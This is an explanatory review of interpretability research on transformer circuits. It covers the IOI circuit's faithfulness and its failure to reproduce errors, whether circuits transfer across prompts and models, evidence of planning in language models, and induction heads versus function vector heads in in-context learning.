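| IOI circuit | Faithfulness | Right answers | Right answers, close calls | Errors |
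|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5 | 94.9 | 15.2 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3 | 91.1 | 11.8 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1 | 81.9 | 41.7 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 98.3 | 93.0 | 11.4 |

Wang and colleagues' manual circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8 per cent of prompts, but it reproduces fewer than one in six of the model's errors. Its faithfulness of 0.956 is not directly comparable with the original 87 per cent, because the 0.956 is measured on a scale where 0 is the score with everything ablated.

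The ACDC and Edge Pruning circuits favour the right name more strongly than the model does, so they should turn many of the model's narrow errors into right answers. This cannot explain the manual circuit's result, because that circuit's average preference for the right name is slightly weaker than the model's.

The three automated methods searched for circuits that match the model's output probabilities, without using the right answers. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy and colleagues had found that low KL divergence from the model was the simplest and most robust target for such searches. But when the model errs on fewer than 1 per cent of prompts, a circuit can achieve a low average divergence without reproducing most of those errors.

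### Errors near the decision boundary

One objection is that errors tend to be close calls, which any small difference between the circuit and the model could reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired errors with correct answers that had a similar gap between the model's scores for its top two names. They could match 805 of the 884 errors.

The gap shrank in all four circuits but remained large. On equally close calls, the manual circuit chose the right name 94.9 per cent of the time when the model was right and 85.2 per cent of the time when the model was wrong. Its choice on these calls therefore depends only a little on the model's.

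Under resample ablation, the manual circuit's agreement with the model on errors rises to 40.6 per cent, but its agreement on right answers falls to 91.2 per cent. At these rates, the circuit would choose the wrong name on about 9,100 of the 100,000 test prompts, and the model would make the same choice on only about 360 of those. Agreement on errors can therefore mislead unless researchers also report agreement on right answers.

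Giving errors more weight involved a similar trade-off. In a separate test with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues made errors account for half of the total divergence that the search minimises. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent on errors but fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent on right answers.

They also tried taking replacement activations from prompts that the model gets wrong. This improved agreement on errors, but adding a constant to the subject's logit reproduced at least as many errors. Better agreement on errors is therefore weak evidence of a better mechanism unless the improvement is larger than the one from adding a constant.

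Results on other tasks varied. On docstrings under mean ablation, the manual circuit matched 77.1 per cent of right answers and 35.8 per cent of errors, while an EAP-IG circuit matched 65.6 per cent of right answers and 69.4 per cent of errors. On multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1 per cent of the edges of Google's Gemma 2 2B matched 80.3 per cent of right answers and 54.4 per cent of errors. Errors made up 38 per cent of the prompts used in the search for this circuit, so their rarity cannot fully explain why it matched them less often.

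Some of these gaps disappeared when right answers were compared with errors that were equally close calls for the model. On the harder science questions, a circuit with 2 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's edges matched 80.0 per cent of all the model's right answers and 54.9 per cent of its errors. When only the equally close right answers were counted, the circuit matched 46.7 per cent of them.

### Restoring the missing heads

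Zhang and colleagues next asked whether heads outside the manual circuit could account for the missing errors. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each a single head at one token position. The search rewarded agreement on errors and penalised both extra nodes and any loss of more than half a percentage point on right answers.

The final circuit had 63 more nodes than the original. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent on errors and fell from 99.34 to 98.93 per cent on right answers. Randomly chosen additions of the same structure reached between 17 and 41 per cent agreement on errors. Shifting the original circuit's scores towards the subject, with the same loss of agreement on right answers, reached only 20.4 per cent on errors, so the added heads do much more than make the subject more likely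 on every prompt.

The improvement also held under resample ablation, where agreement rose on both errors (from 40.9 to 60.9 per cent) and right answers (from 91.4 to 97.7 per cent). This is stronger evidence than the result with mean ablation, because the gain on errors came without a loss on right answers.

The extended circuit is still a poor predictor of when the model will fail. Based on the rates under mean ablation, it gave the wrong name on about 445 of the 26,000 prompts, and the model made the same mistake on only 169 of those. It also has more than three times as many nodes as the original. On another 5,200 prompts, the loss on right answers was 0.85 points, above the limit used in the search.

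### How one error arises

One of the errors that the extended circuit reproduces comes from the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". GPT-2 small prefers "Courtney", while the manual circuit chooses "Sara". Zhang and colleagues trace the error through these steps:

1. Heads outside the manual circuit carry information from the object, "bone".
2. This information changes how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name "Courtney".
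3. The signal from the S-inhibition heads leads the name movers to attend more to "Courtney".
4. The name movers copy "Courtney" to the output.

They tested this account on all 137 errors that the extension added. Inserting only the changed S-inhibition signal into the manual circuit made it choose the wrong name in 120 cases. In another experiment, they left the prompt unchanged but gave the added heads information about a "snack" instead of the actual object. This restored the correct name in 107 cases. When they held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed during this change, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared.

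Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, but some bypasses them. The experiments don't show why a bone favours "Courtney".

Zhang and colleagues also found that five heads in the model's first layer alter the representation of the recipient's name, which changes the keys that later heads use to find it. Inserting the changed keys into the manual circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

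### Whether the gift matters

The three-step algorithm for IOI ignores the object that one person gives another. The traced errors and the failures with kisses and necklaces suggest that this omission matters. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* provides less direct evidence. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255.

The study counts any first word other than the right name as a failure, even "the", so these failures need not involve the wrong name and are not comparable with the 884 errors above. The study also says that its eight objects come from Wang and colleagues' list, but the eight objects in the IOI dataset that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used are different, except for a drink, and do not include keys.

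The paper's attempt to explain the failures is useful mainly as a warning. A sparse autoencoder feature labelled "cryptographic keys" was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. But removing the feature didn't help. The model then got two of the 45 prompts right instead of three. When the researchers repeated the analysis with four other random seeds, a different feature was most strongly associated with failure each time, while prompts about keys still failed at least 75 per cent of the time. The object's effect on the output was stable, but the feature that seemed to explain this effect did not cause it, at least on its own.

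### Whether a circuit has to explain errors

One defence of the manual circuit is that it was only meant to explain how the model succeeds. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, which it can do without making the same mistakes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, treats finding the components that help performance and matching the model's full behaviour as separate, equally valid goals.

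The defence is most persuasive when a model's successes and failures have different causes. *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes errors in balancing parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. If so, a circuit containing only the sound mechanisms would be a partial but coherent explanation.

The IOI errors don't seem to divide this way. In 120 of the 137 traced cases, the heads that normally produce the right answer produced the wrong one after receiving a different signal. The object probably also influences those heads on many prompts the model gets right, without changing the answer. If so, the manual circuit leaves out part of how the model ordinarily chooses between the names.

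The choice of ablation may have hidden this influence. Wang and colleagues averaged over reference prompts with varying objects, which removes information about the particular object from every head outside the circuit. As Miller and colleagues argued, the ablation helps define the task, and this one gave the object little chance to affect the result.

The original paper gave the ability to "identify and fix model errors" as a reason to study mechanisms, and it used the circuit to predict a class of mistakes. Shi and colleagues say the goal is often to replicate the model's behaviour, which includes its errors.

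A study with that goal can still use an unsuitable score. *MIB* measures how closely a circuit matches the model using the average logit difference, so it can also miss particular errors. On the easier science questions, Zhang and colleagues' circuits for Gemma scored 0.039 on this measure, where 0 is best. Yet at several circuit sizes, they reproduced the model's errors 15 to 21 percentage points less often than its equally close right answers.

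Zhang and colleagues argue that a circuit must reproduce the model's exact errors to explain its behaviour. That is too strict for a claim that covers only the model's correct answers, but reasonable for a claim about how the model chooses between the names. Reproducing errors also matters for diagnosing them, since a circuit that answers "Sara" cannot explain why GPT-2 small answered "Courtney".

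## The same circuits on other prompts and in other models

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small using prompts built from 15 sentence templates. The circuit fails on some ordinary prompts of that kind. It also may not explain how GPT-2 small does the same task when the prompt is worded differently, or how other models do it.

### Prompts that should defeat the algorithm

The three-step algorithm gives no answer when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues had tried such prompts only on the whole model, but Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the circuit on them in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. One variant adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so Mary's name appears twice. Another also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so her name appears three times. The table gives mean logit differences on 200 prompts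 of each kind.

| Mentions of the recipient | Whole model | Published circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model still gives "Mary" the higher probability. A logit difference of 2.12 makes the right name about eight times as likely as the wrong one, or 89 per cent against 11 when only those two names are considered. Nainani and colleagues write that the model prefers the right name about 89 per cent of the time, but they seem to have converted the average logit difference into a probability rather than counted prompts. When Wang and colleagues counted similar prompts, the right name scored higher on about 77 per cent of them.

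The published circuit outperforms the model it is supposed to explain. When the prompt mentions Mary three times, the circuit's logit difference is 2.6 times the model's. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to how the circuit is tested. Ablating everything outside the circuit leaves only the second "John" with a path to the end of the sentence through the duplicate token and induction heads. The repeated "Mary" cannot reach those heads, so the ablation effectively determines which name is suppressed.

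They call this "S2 hacking", after their label for the second mention of the subject. It is clearest in L8H6, an S-inhibition head. In the whole model, this head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". Ordinary IOI prompts could not reveal the problem because they repeat only John's name.

To find out how the full model handles the new prompts, Nainani and colleagues repeated the path-patching search on them. The same heads had the largest effects, and no new head had a substantial direct effect on the answer. The researchers also restored the blocked paths from the extra mentions of Mary. Each extra mention added 10 edges, increasing the circuit from 110 edges to 120 and then 130. The extended circuits recovered 77 and 79 per cent of the model's logit difference.

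Nainani and colleagues report that all 26 heads carry over, and that the new circuits' edges overlap with the old ones by 92 and 85 per cent. The edge figures are weaker evidence of reuse than the new search over all heads, because the researchers started from the published circuit and only added to it.

How the model chooses between two repeated names remains unclear. Part of the answer may be that L7H3 and L7H9 attend mainly to the second "John" even in the whole model. The order of the names also matters, since with two mentions of Mary, the model's logit difference is 2.83 when Mary comes first and 1.20 when John does. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the previous token head L2H2 determines the choice, because it attends about twice as strongly to whichever name comes first.

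That explanation seems to predict the opposite of the observed result. By their own account, stronger attention to "Mary" at this stage should help later heads mark her name as a repeat and suppress it, yet the model does better when her name comes first. The model therefore uses the same heads in mostly the same roles on these prompts, but it does not follow the published algorithm.

### Circuits found on one wording and tested on another

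Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, including IOI, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, they left out the tasks it could not do. Each circuit contained 5 per cent of the model's edges. They then tested each circuit on a related variant and counted a failure when it scored lower than that variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

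Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. For IOI alone, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. IOI circuits transferred least well when labels replaced the names, as in "Person X gave a drink to Person". In all three models, the circuit for names failed to transfer to the label prompts, and the circuit for labels failed to transfer to the name prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names had a faithfulness of 0.56 on the label prompts, compared with 0.83 for the circuit for labels.

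The two circuits also shared few edges. Their overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, was 0.30. Circuits from two halves of the same set of prompts had an overlap of 0.58, and random circuits of this size would have 0.03.

Rai and colleagues treat circuits' failure to transfer in both directions as their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task. Judging by their full results for GPT-2 small, some transfer failures probably reflect a poor search for circuits. The name prompts come in two orders. A circuit found only on those that mention the giver first scored 0.77 on the label prompts and 0.85 on the full set of name prompts, while the circuit found on that full set scored only 0.73 on it. The search therefore did not find the best 5 per cent of edges for the full set.

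One of their variants closely resembles the prompts with two Marys. The circuit for ordinary names scored 0.61 on it, slightly above the 0.56 of the variant's own circuit. S2 hacking cannot explain this success, because the replacement activations came from prompts that still repeated Mary's name. This gives some independent support to the finding that GPT-2 small reuses its IOI components when both names repeat.

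The evidence for different mechanisms is stronger in a task where the model is told which of eight objects is in each box and then names the object in one box. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit for the last box scored 0.93. Transfer generally weakened as the boxes got further apart in the list. But the circuit for the last box did well on questions about the first, so the two circuits may share a mechanism that one of them covers more fully.

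A faithfulness score cannot show how many mechanisms a circuit contains. Rai and colleagues showed this by searching for a single circuit on an equal mixture of IOI prompts and repeated sequences of names, which the model has to continue. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit scored only 0.24 on the sequences, and the sequence circuit scored −0.47 on IOI. The mixture circuit scored 0.63 on both. It looks like two circuits joined together, since about 39 per cent of its edges came only from the IOI circuit, 32 per cent only from the sequence circuit and 27 per cent from both.

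They therefore propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each, before searching for circuits. The groups cleanly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

### Different edges, same computation

The opposite mistake is to infer different mechanisms from circuits that merely look different. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. The model read five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and had to produce the sixth. The researchers ran ACDC three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

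The 75 circuits looked specialised. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, only 15 per cent of all the edges found appeared in every condition. But two runs on the same band also produced different circuits, with an average overlap of 0.385 in the largest model.

The researchers tested whether the edges found for only one band helped mainly on that band by adding them to the edges common to all bands. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

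To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and used ablations to confirm that the rules relied on different components. The tests detected this difference. The negative result for word frequency is therefore fairly convincing, although the tests could miss accuracy advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points and did not look for specialisation at particular token positions.

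These results are also relevant to one-way transfer, the most common outcome in Rai and colleagues' study. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from rarer words were 92 per cent accurate on more common words, while circuits from more common words were only 72 per cent accurate on rarer ones. The rarer words' circuits were larger and contained most of the other circuits' edges, so one-way transfer can occur without a second mechanism. Size cannot explain one-way transfer in Rai and colleagues' study, because all circuits for a model had the same number of edges, but one circuit could still have included more of the useful edges.

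### How the comparison affects the answer

The overlap between two circuits depends on what researchers count. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs and compared an ordinary version with one in which training had forced 75 per cent of the weights to zero.

The ten most used attention heads from each circuit had an overlap of 0.67, which suggests that the two models share much of their mechanism. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by the order it listed them. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.16, about the same as a random baseline.

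A high overlap also has to be compared with chance. Two extractions from the same model shared 0.78 to 0.80 of their leading groups of connections, but in the sparse model random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu's ranking of three training conditions by circuit size was more robust. For each type of circuit, the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads differently.

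### Same heads, same roles or same algorithm

A claim that a circuit recurs can mean that the same heads perform the task, that heads with the same roles perform it, or that the model follows the same algorithm. Only the last two meanings make sense across models, because L9H6 in GPT-2 small and L9H6 in a Pythia model share only their position in the architecture.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium. They then compared it with that model's circuit for Colored Objects, a task that lists several coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. The two circuits shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads.

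GPT-2 medium did worse on the colour task than on IOI despite the shared heads, answering only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to make the circuit behave as it does on IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The model therefore seems to have had suitable components but not to have used them in the same way as on IOI.

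The 78 per cent overlap comes from one extraction per task and counts whole heads, not the connections between them. In the copying task from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The improvement from adjusting four heads is better evidence of functional similarity than the overlap is.

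In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads gained and lost roles during training, but the types of component and the overall algorithm for IOI persisted and recurred across model sizes. This supports the claim about roles and algorithm and is evidence against treating a list of heads as the mechanism. All the models belong to one family with similar training data, so the result is weaker evidence about models from other developers.

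Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, dispensed with heads and looked for a small set of directions that carry a task's information. Let H contain a model's activations at one layer, with one row per prompt, and let J record how strongly each number in those activations affects the outputs of interest. The method computes

H Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ

and maps the leading columns of U back into activation space. This picks out directions that both vary between prompts and affect the output. If P projects an activation h onto these directions, they count as sufficient when Ph preserves performance and as necessary when h − Ph reduces it to near chance.

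Schiffman trained three small transformers from different random starting points to predict a sequence with four possible states. Their weights had almost nothing in common, and their three-dimensional "cores" pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. After a linear change of coordinates, though, the cores' contents correlated at about 0.99, and their dynamics matched those of the process that generated the data.

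For IOI, Schiffman reports compact cores at two sites in each of six models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 32B. A linear operator connects the two sites and transfers across model families. These results extend the evidence well beyond GPT-2 and Pythia, but they are weaker than evidence for a shared algorithm. Any model that solves the task has to represent the answer somewhere, and two models could arrive at similar representations by different steps. Finding the cores also does not show which heads produce them.

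### Testing a claim about a closed model

Whether a finding transfers to other models matters most when outside researchers cannot examine the original. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model whose weights are not public, plans rhymes ahead. After a line ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line.

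Lindsey and colleagues then changed those features. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". The earlier words in each line also changed to fit the new ending. These experiments are much stronger evidence of planning than just finding the features active, since the model might have represented possible rhymes without using them until the last word.

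Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this distinction into two conditions. An internal representation counts as a plan if it causes the model to produce a particular later word or idea and shapes the preceding text so that the word or idea fits. They tested open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

The simpler tasks included choosing between "a" and "an". A model about to write "accountant" should write "an" first, and in models that planned, features for "accountant" caused them to write "an". Larger models planned more often, and the less successful models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had early versions of the mechanism. On rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, which could satisfy the first condition, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. Steering models towards a chosen word in prose produced some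 planning, with more in larger models.

The open-model results make it more credible that language models plan, but they reproduce the rhyme result only in part. They are also not fully independent, since Emmanuel Ameisen worked on the method behind the Haiku study. They cannot establish what Haiku does, because Haiku may plan rhymes as a result of its size or training even if the Qwen3 models rarely do. Even a Qwen3 model that planned every couplet would show only that a language model can work this way. Confirming the claim about Haiku would require an independent group to repeat the interventions on Haiku.

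## Induction heads or function vector heads: what drives learning from examples in the prompt

The IOI circuit explains how one model completes one kind of sentence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made a broader claim, covering almost any text and transformers of every size. It proposed that induction heads, a type of attention head, might account for most in-context learning, in which a model improves by using material in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Later researchers found that another type, function vector heads, matters more when a model has to answer a question after seeing a few examples.

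### Completing a repeated pattern

Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next word. Two heads in different layers can find it together:

1. At the first "sat", a previous token head records that the preceding word was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", an induction head looks for a position whose record matches the current word, and finds "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" to the current position, which raises its logit.

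These steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. They need at least two layers, because the induction head reads what the previous-token head has written. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another mechanism with the same result, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

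They could trace these steps in the weights only in small models without MLPs. For larger models, they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raise that token's logit.

### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Across 34 models, this advantage grew abruptly, usually after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The average loss at token 500 had been less than 0.15 lower than at token 50. The gap grew to about 0.4, then stayed the same for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the later token about 1.5 times the probability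 it gives the earlier one.

Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor much of the advantage. The models' predictions also changed as induction would cause them to. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which recurs, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

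Two things that appear together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction easier. They let each head mix the key at position j, which the head matches against its query, with the key before it:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1. With this change, a single head can match on the preceding token without help from another layer. One-layer models then gained the advantage at later tokens, and deeper models gained it earlier in training.

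The strongest evidence came from ablating the induction heads in small attention-only models, which eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues considered the same experiment only suggestive in small models with MLPs, because in-context learning there could also depend on MLPs and attention working together. They had no ablations for their full-scale models.

For large models, the evidence consisted of correlation, analogy and examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that copied random sequences also attended to corresponding words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another head was tested on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colons, it placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier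 lines of the right category. These examples suggest a "fuzzy" kind of induction, in which the earlier item only has to resemble the current one. They show that some induction heads can do more than literal copying, but not that most in-context learning depends on them.

Olsson and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and they also described the main alternative explanation. The abrupt change could be the point when a model learns to combine heads in different layers, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. In a large model, those other mechanisms might together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

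### Giving antonyms without examples

One candidate for such a mechanism came from prompts that show a task by example. After "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model should answer "small", which literal induction cannot produce because the word appears nowhere in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where the model represents the task itself.

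"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" starts with a simple test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the model's activation at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added this average to its activation on a new word given without examples. When they did this at layer 12, the model gave the right antonym 24.3 per cent of the time.

To find a stronger signal, Todd and colleagues tested each attention head separately:

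1. They recorded the head's average output over prompts with correct examples of a task.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

They repeated this over many tasks and chose the ten of GPT-J's 448 heads with the largest average effect. The function vector for a task is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs on that task. Researchers now call these heads function vector heads.

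The table gives accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French. Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered correctly after ten proper examples, so 100 per cent would mean that the vector fully replaces the examples.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
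| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with a real word in place of x, GPT-J produced an antonym 2.4 per cent of the time. Adding the antonym vector raised this to 52.7 per cent, even though the correct completion is a synonym. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it starts a computation in the layers that follow rather than containing the answer.

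These experiments show that the heads' output is enough to produce much of the behaviour. They do not show that the model needs those heads when it has proper examples. They also do not settle how different the heads are from induction heads, since both attend to the answers in the examples. Todd and colleagues found that some of these heads did not behave like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens.

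### A score for each type of head

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two types of head directly in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Neither of them co-wrote either of the earlier papers.

They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they generated 50 random tokens r₁ to r₅₀ and repeated them as r′₁ to r′₅₀. If A(x → y) is the attention that the head pays from token x to token y, the score is

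induction score = Σ A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

averaged over 1,000 sequences and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A head scores 1 if, at every repeated token, it attends only to the token that came next the first time.

The function vector score is the causal effect from the earlier study. With p̃ for a prompt with shuffled answers, y for the right answer and ā for the head's average output on proper prompts, it is

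function vector score = P(y | p̃, head output set to ā) − P(y | p̃)

averaged over tasks and prompts.

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function vector score. In seven of the 12 models the two groups had no head in common, and in the others they shared 5 to 15 per cent. The scores were still related. In most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and the same was true of induction heads' function vector scores. Function vector heads tended to lie in slightly later layers than induction heads.

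In a separate check, they added up the outputs of the top function vector heads and inserted the sum into shuffled prompts for 40 tasks. This restored most of the accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B. The result independently confirms the main finding of Todd and colleagues.

### Ablating each type without the other

The overlap matters because removing induction heads may also remove heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations twice. In the first version, they removed the top-scoring heads of one type, regardless of how those heads scored for the other type. In the second, they skipped any head in the top 2 per cent for the other type. They removed between 1 and 20 per cent of all heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the tasks, and compared the results with removing random heads.

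They measured few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly after ten examples, on 19 test tasks with 100 prompts each. None of these tasks had been used to compute the function vector scores.

In the first version, removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. When more heads were removed, the effects of removing function vector heads and induction heads converged, but the two sets also had more heads in common.

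With the shared heads excluded, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters now did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two types widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types had similar effects. The general pattern also held when the removed heads' outputs were replaced with zeros or with outputs from other heads.

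The growing gap does not seem to come from stronger function vector heads in larger models, because function vector scores showed no clear trend with model size. Llama 2 had some of the lowest scores.

The comparison favours function vector heads in one respect. They are chosen for their causal effect on answers to few-shot prompts, so they are more likely to matter for those answers than induction heads, which are chosen for their attention on random tokens. Testing on new tasks rules out heads that help with only one task, but it does not remove this advantage. The result was still not guaranteed, because a head that can restore an answer may be redundant.

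The ablations therefore show that large models can still learn from examples without most of the heads that copy random sequences. They are weaker evidence that induction in a broader sense is unimportant, because a head could match on meaning and still score poorly on random tokens.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

The two studies also used different measures. Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones, while Yin and Steinhardt (2025) measured how often a model answers correctly after ten examples. A model can improve on the first measure just by learning which names recur in a novel, which would not help it translate a word into French.

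The 2022 paper explained this distinction and used the loss measure because it does not depend on particular tasks. It also described the two measures as correlated on average. Many later papers treated its conclusion as a claim about few-shot learning.

Yin and Steinhardt tested both measures in the same models. They computed the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens on 10,000 texts, again leaving out the shared heads. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this drop more than removing function vector heads did, the reverse of the result for few-shot accuracy. They think the choice of measure is the most important reason their results conflict with earlier work.

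This removes the direct contradiction, since induction heads could account for much of the improvement late in a text while function vector heads account for most few-shot answers. But the results do not fully support the 2022 claim, even on that paper's own measure. The advantage of induction heads over function vector heads shrank as models grew, and the claim was mainly about large models. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either type affected the drop in loss no more than removing random heads, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier ablations in small models. MLPs may partly explain the difference, because the Pythia and GPT-2 models all have them and the 2022 evidence was clearest in models without them.

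The distinction also casts doubt on the examples of fuzzy induction. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads do more than copy, using examples of translation and category labels that closely resemble few-shot tasks. If large models can perform such tasks without their top induction heads, those examples are weaker evidence of what the models depend on.

### Evidence that induction heads do matter for examples

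*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, by Crosbie and Shutova (2024), measured few-shot accuracy and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, so the two meanings of "in-context learning" cannot explain the disagreement. Crosbie and Shutova tested Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B, both larger than any model in the later study.

They scored heads only by their attention on repeated random tokens and ablated the top 1 or 3 per cent. In Llama 3 8B, which has 1,024 heads, that is about 10 or 31 heads. For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

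In some tasks, the model had to label letter sequences such as "Q A Q A" as "Foo" and sequences with no pattern as "Bar". In others, it had to label pairs of words, for example "Foo" for a fruit and an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture and a profession. The table gives accuracy in per cent after ten examples for tasks with two labels and 20 for tasks with four. Guessing would give 50 and 25 per cent respectively.

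| Task and model | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Top 3% ablated | Pattern blocked in top 3% | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, Llama 3 | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Repeated letters, InternLM2 | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, two labels, Llama 3 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, two labels, InternLM2 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |
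| Word pairs, four labels, Llama 3 | 78.3 | 55.2 | 40.8 | 45.2 | 71.4 |
| Word pairs, four labels, InternLM2 | 77.3 | 67.9 | 41.3 | 37.4 | 73.1 |

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. When Llama 3 had to distinguish subjective from objective sentences, ablating 1 per cent of induction heads removed 63.8 per cent of this benefit, compared with 11.8 per cent for random heads. On film reviews it removed 113 per cent, so the model did worse with examples than without them. On hate speech detection, however, ablating induction heads did no more harm than ablating random heads.

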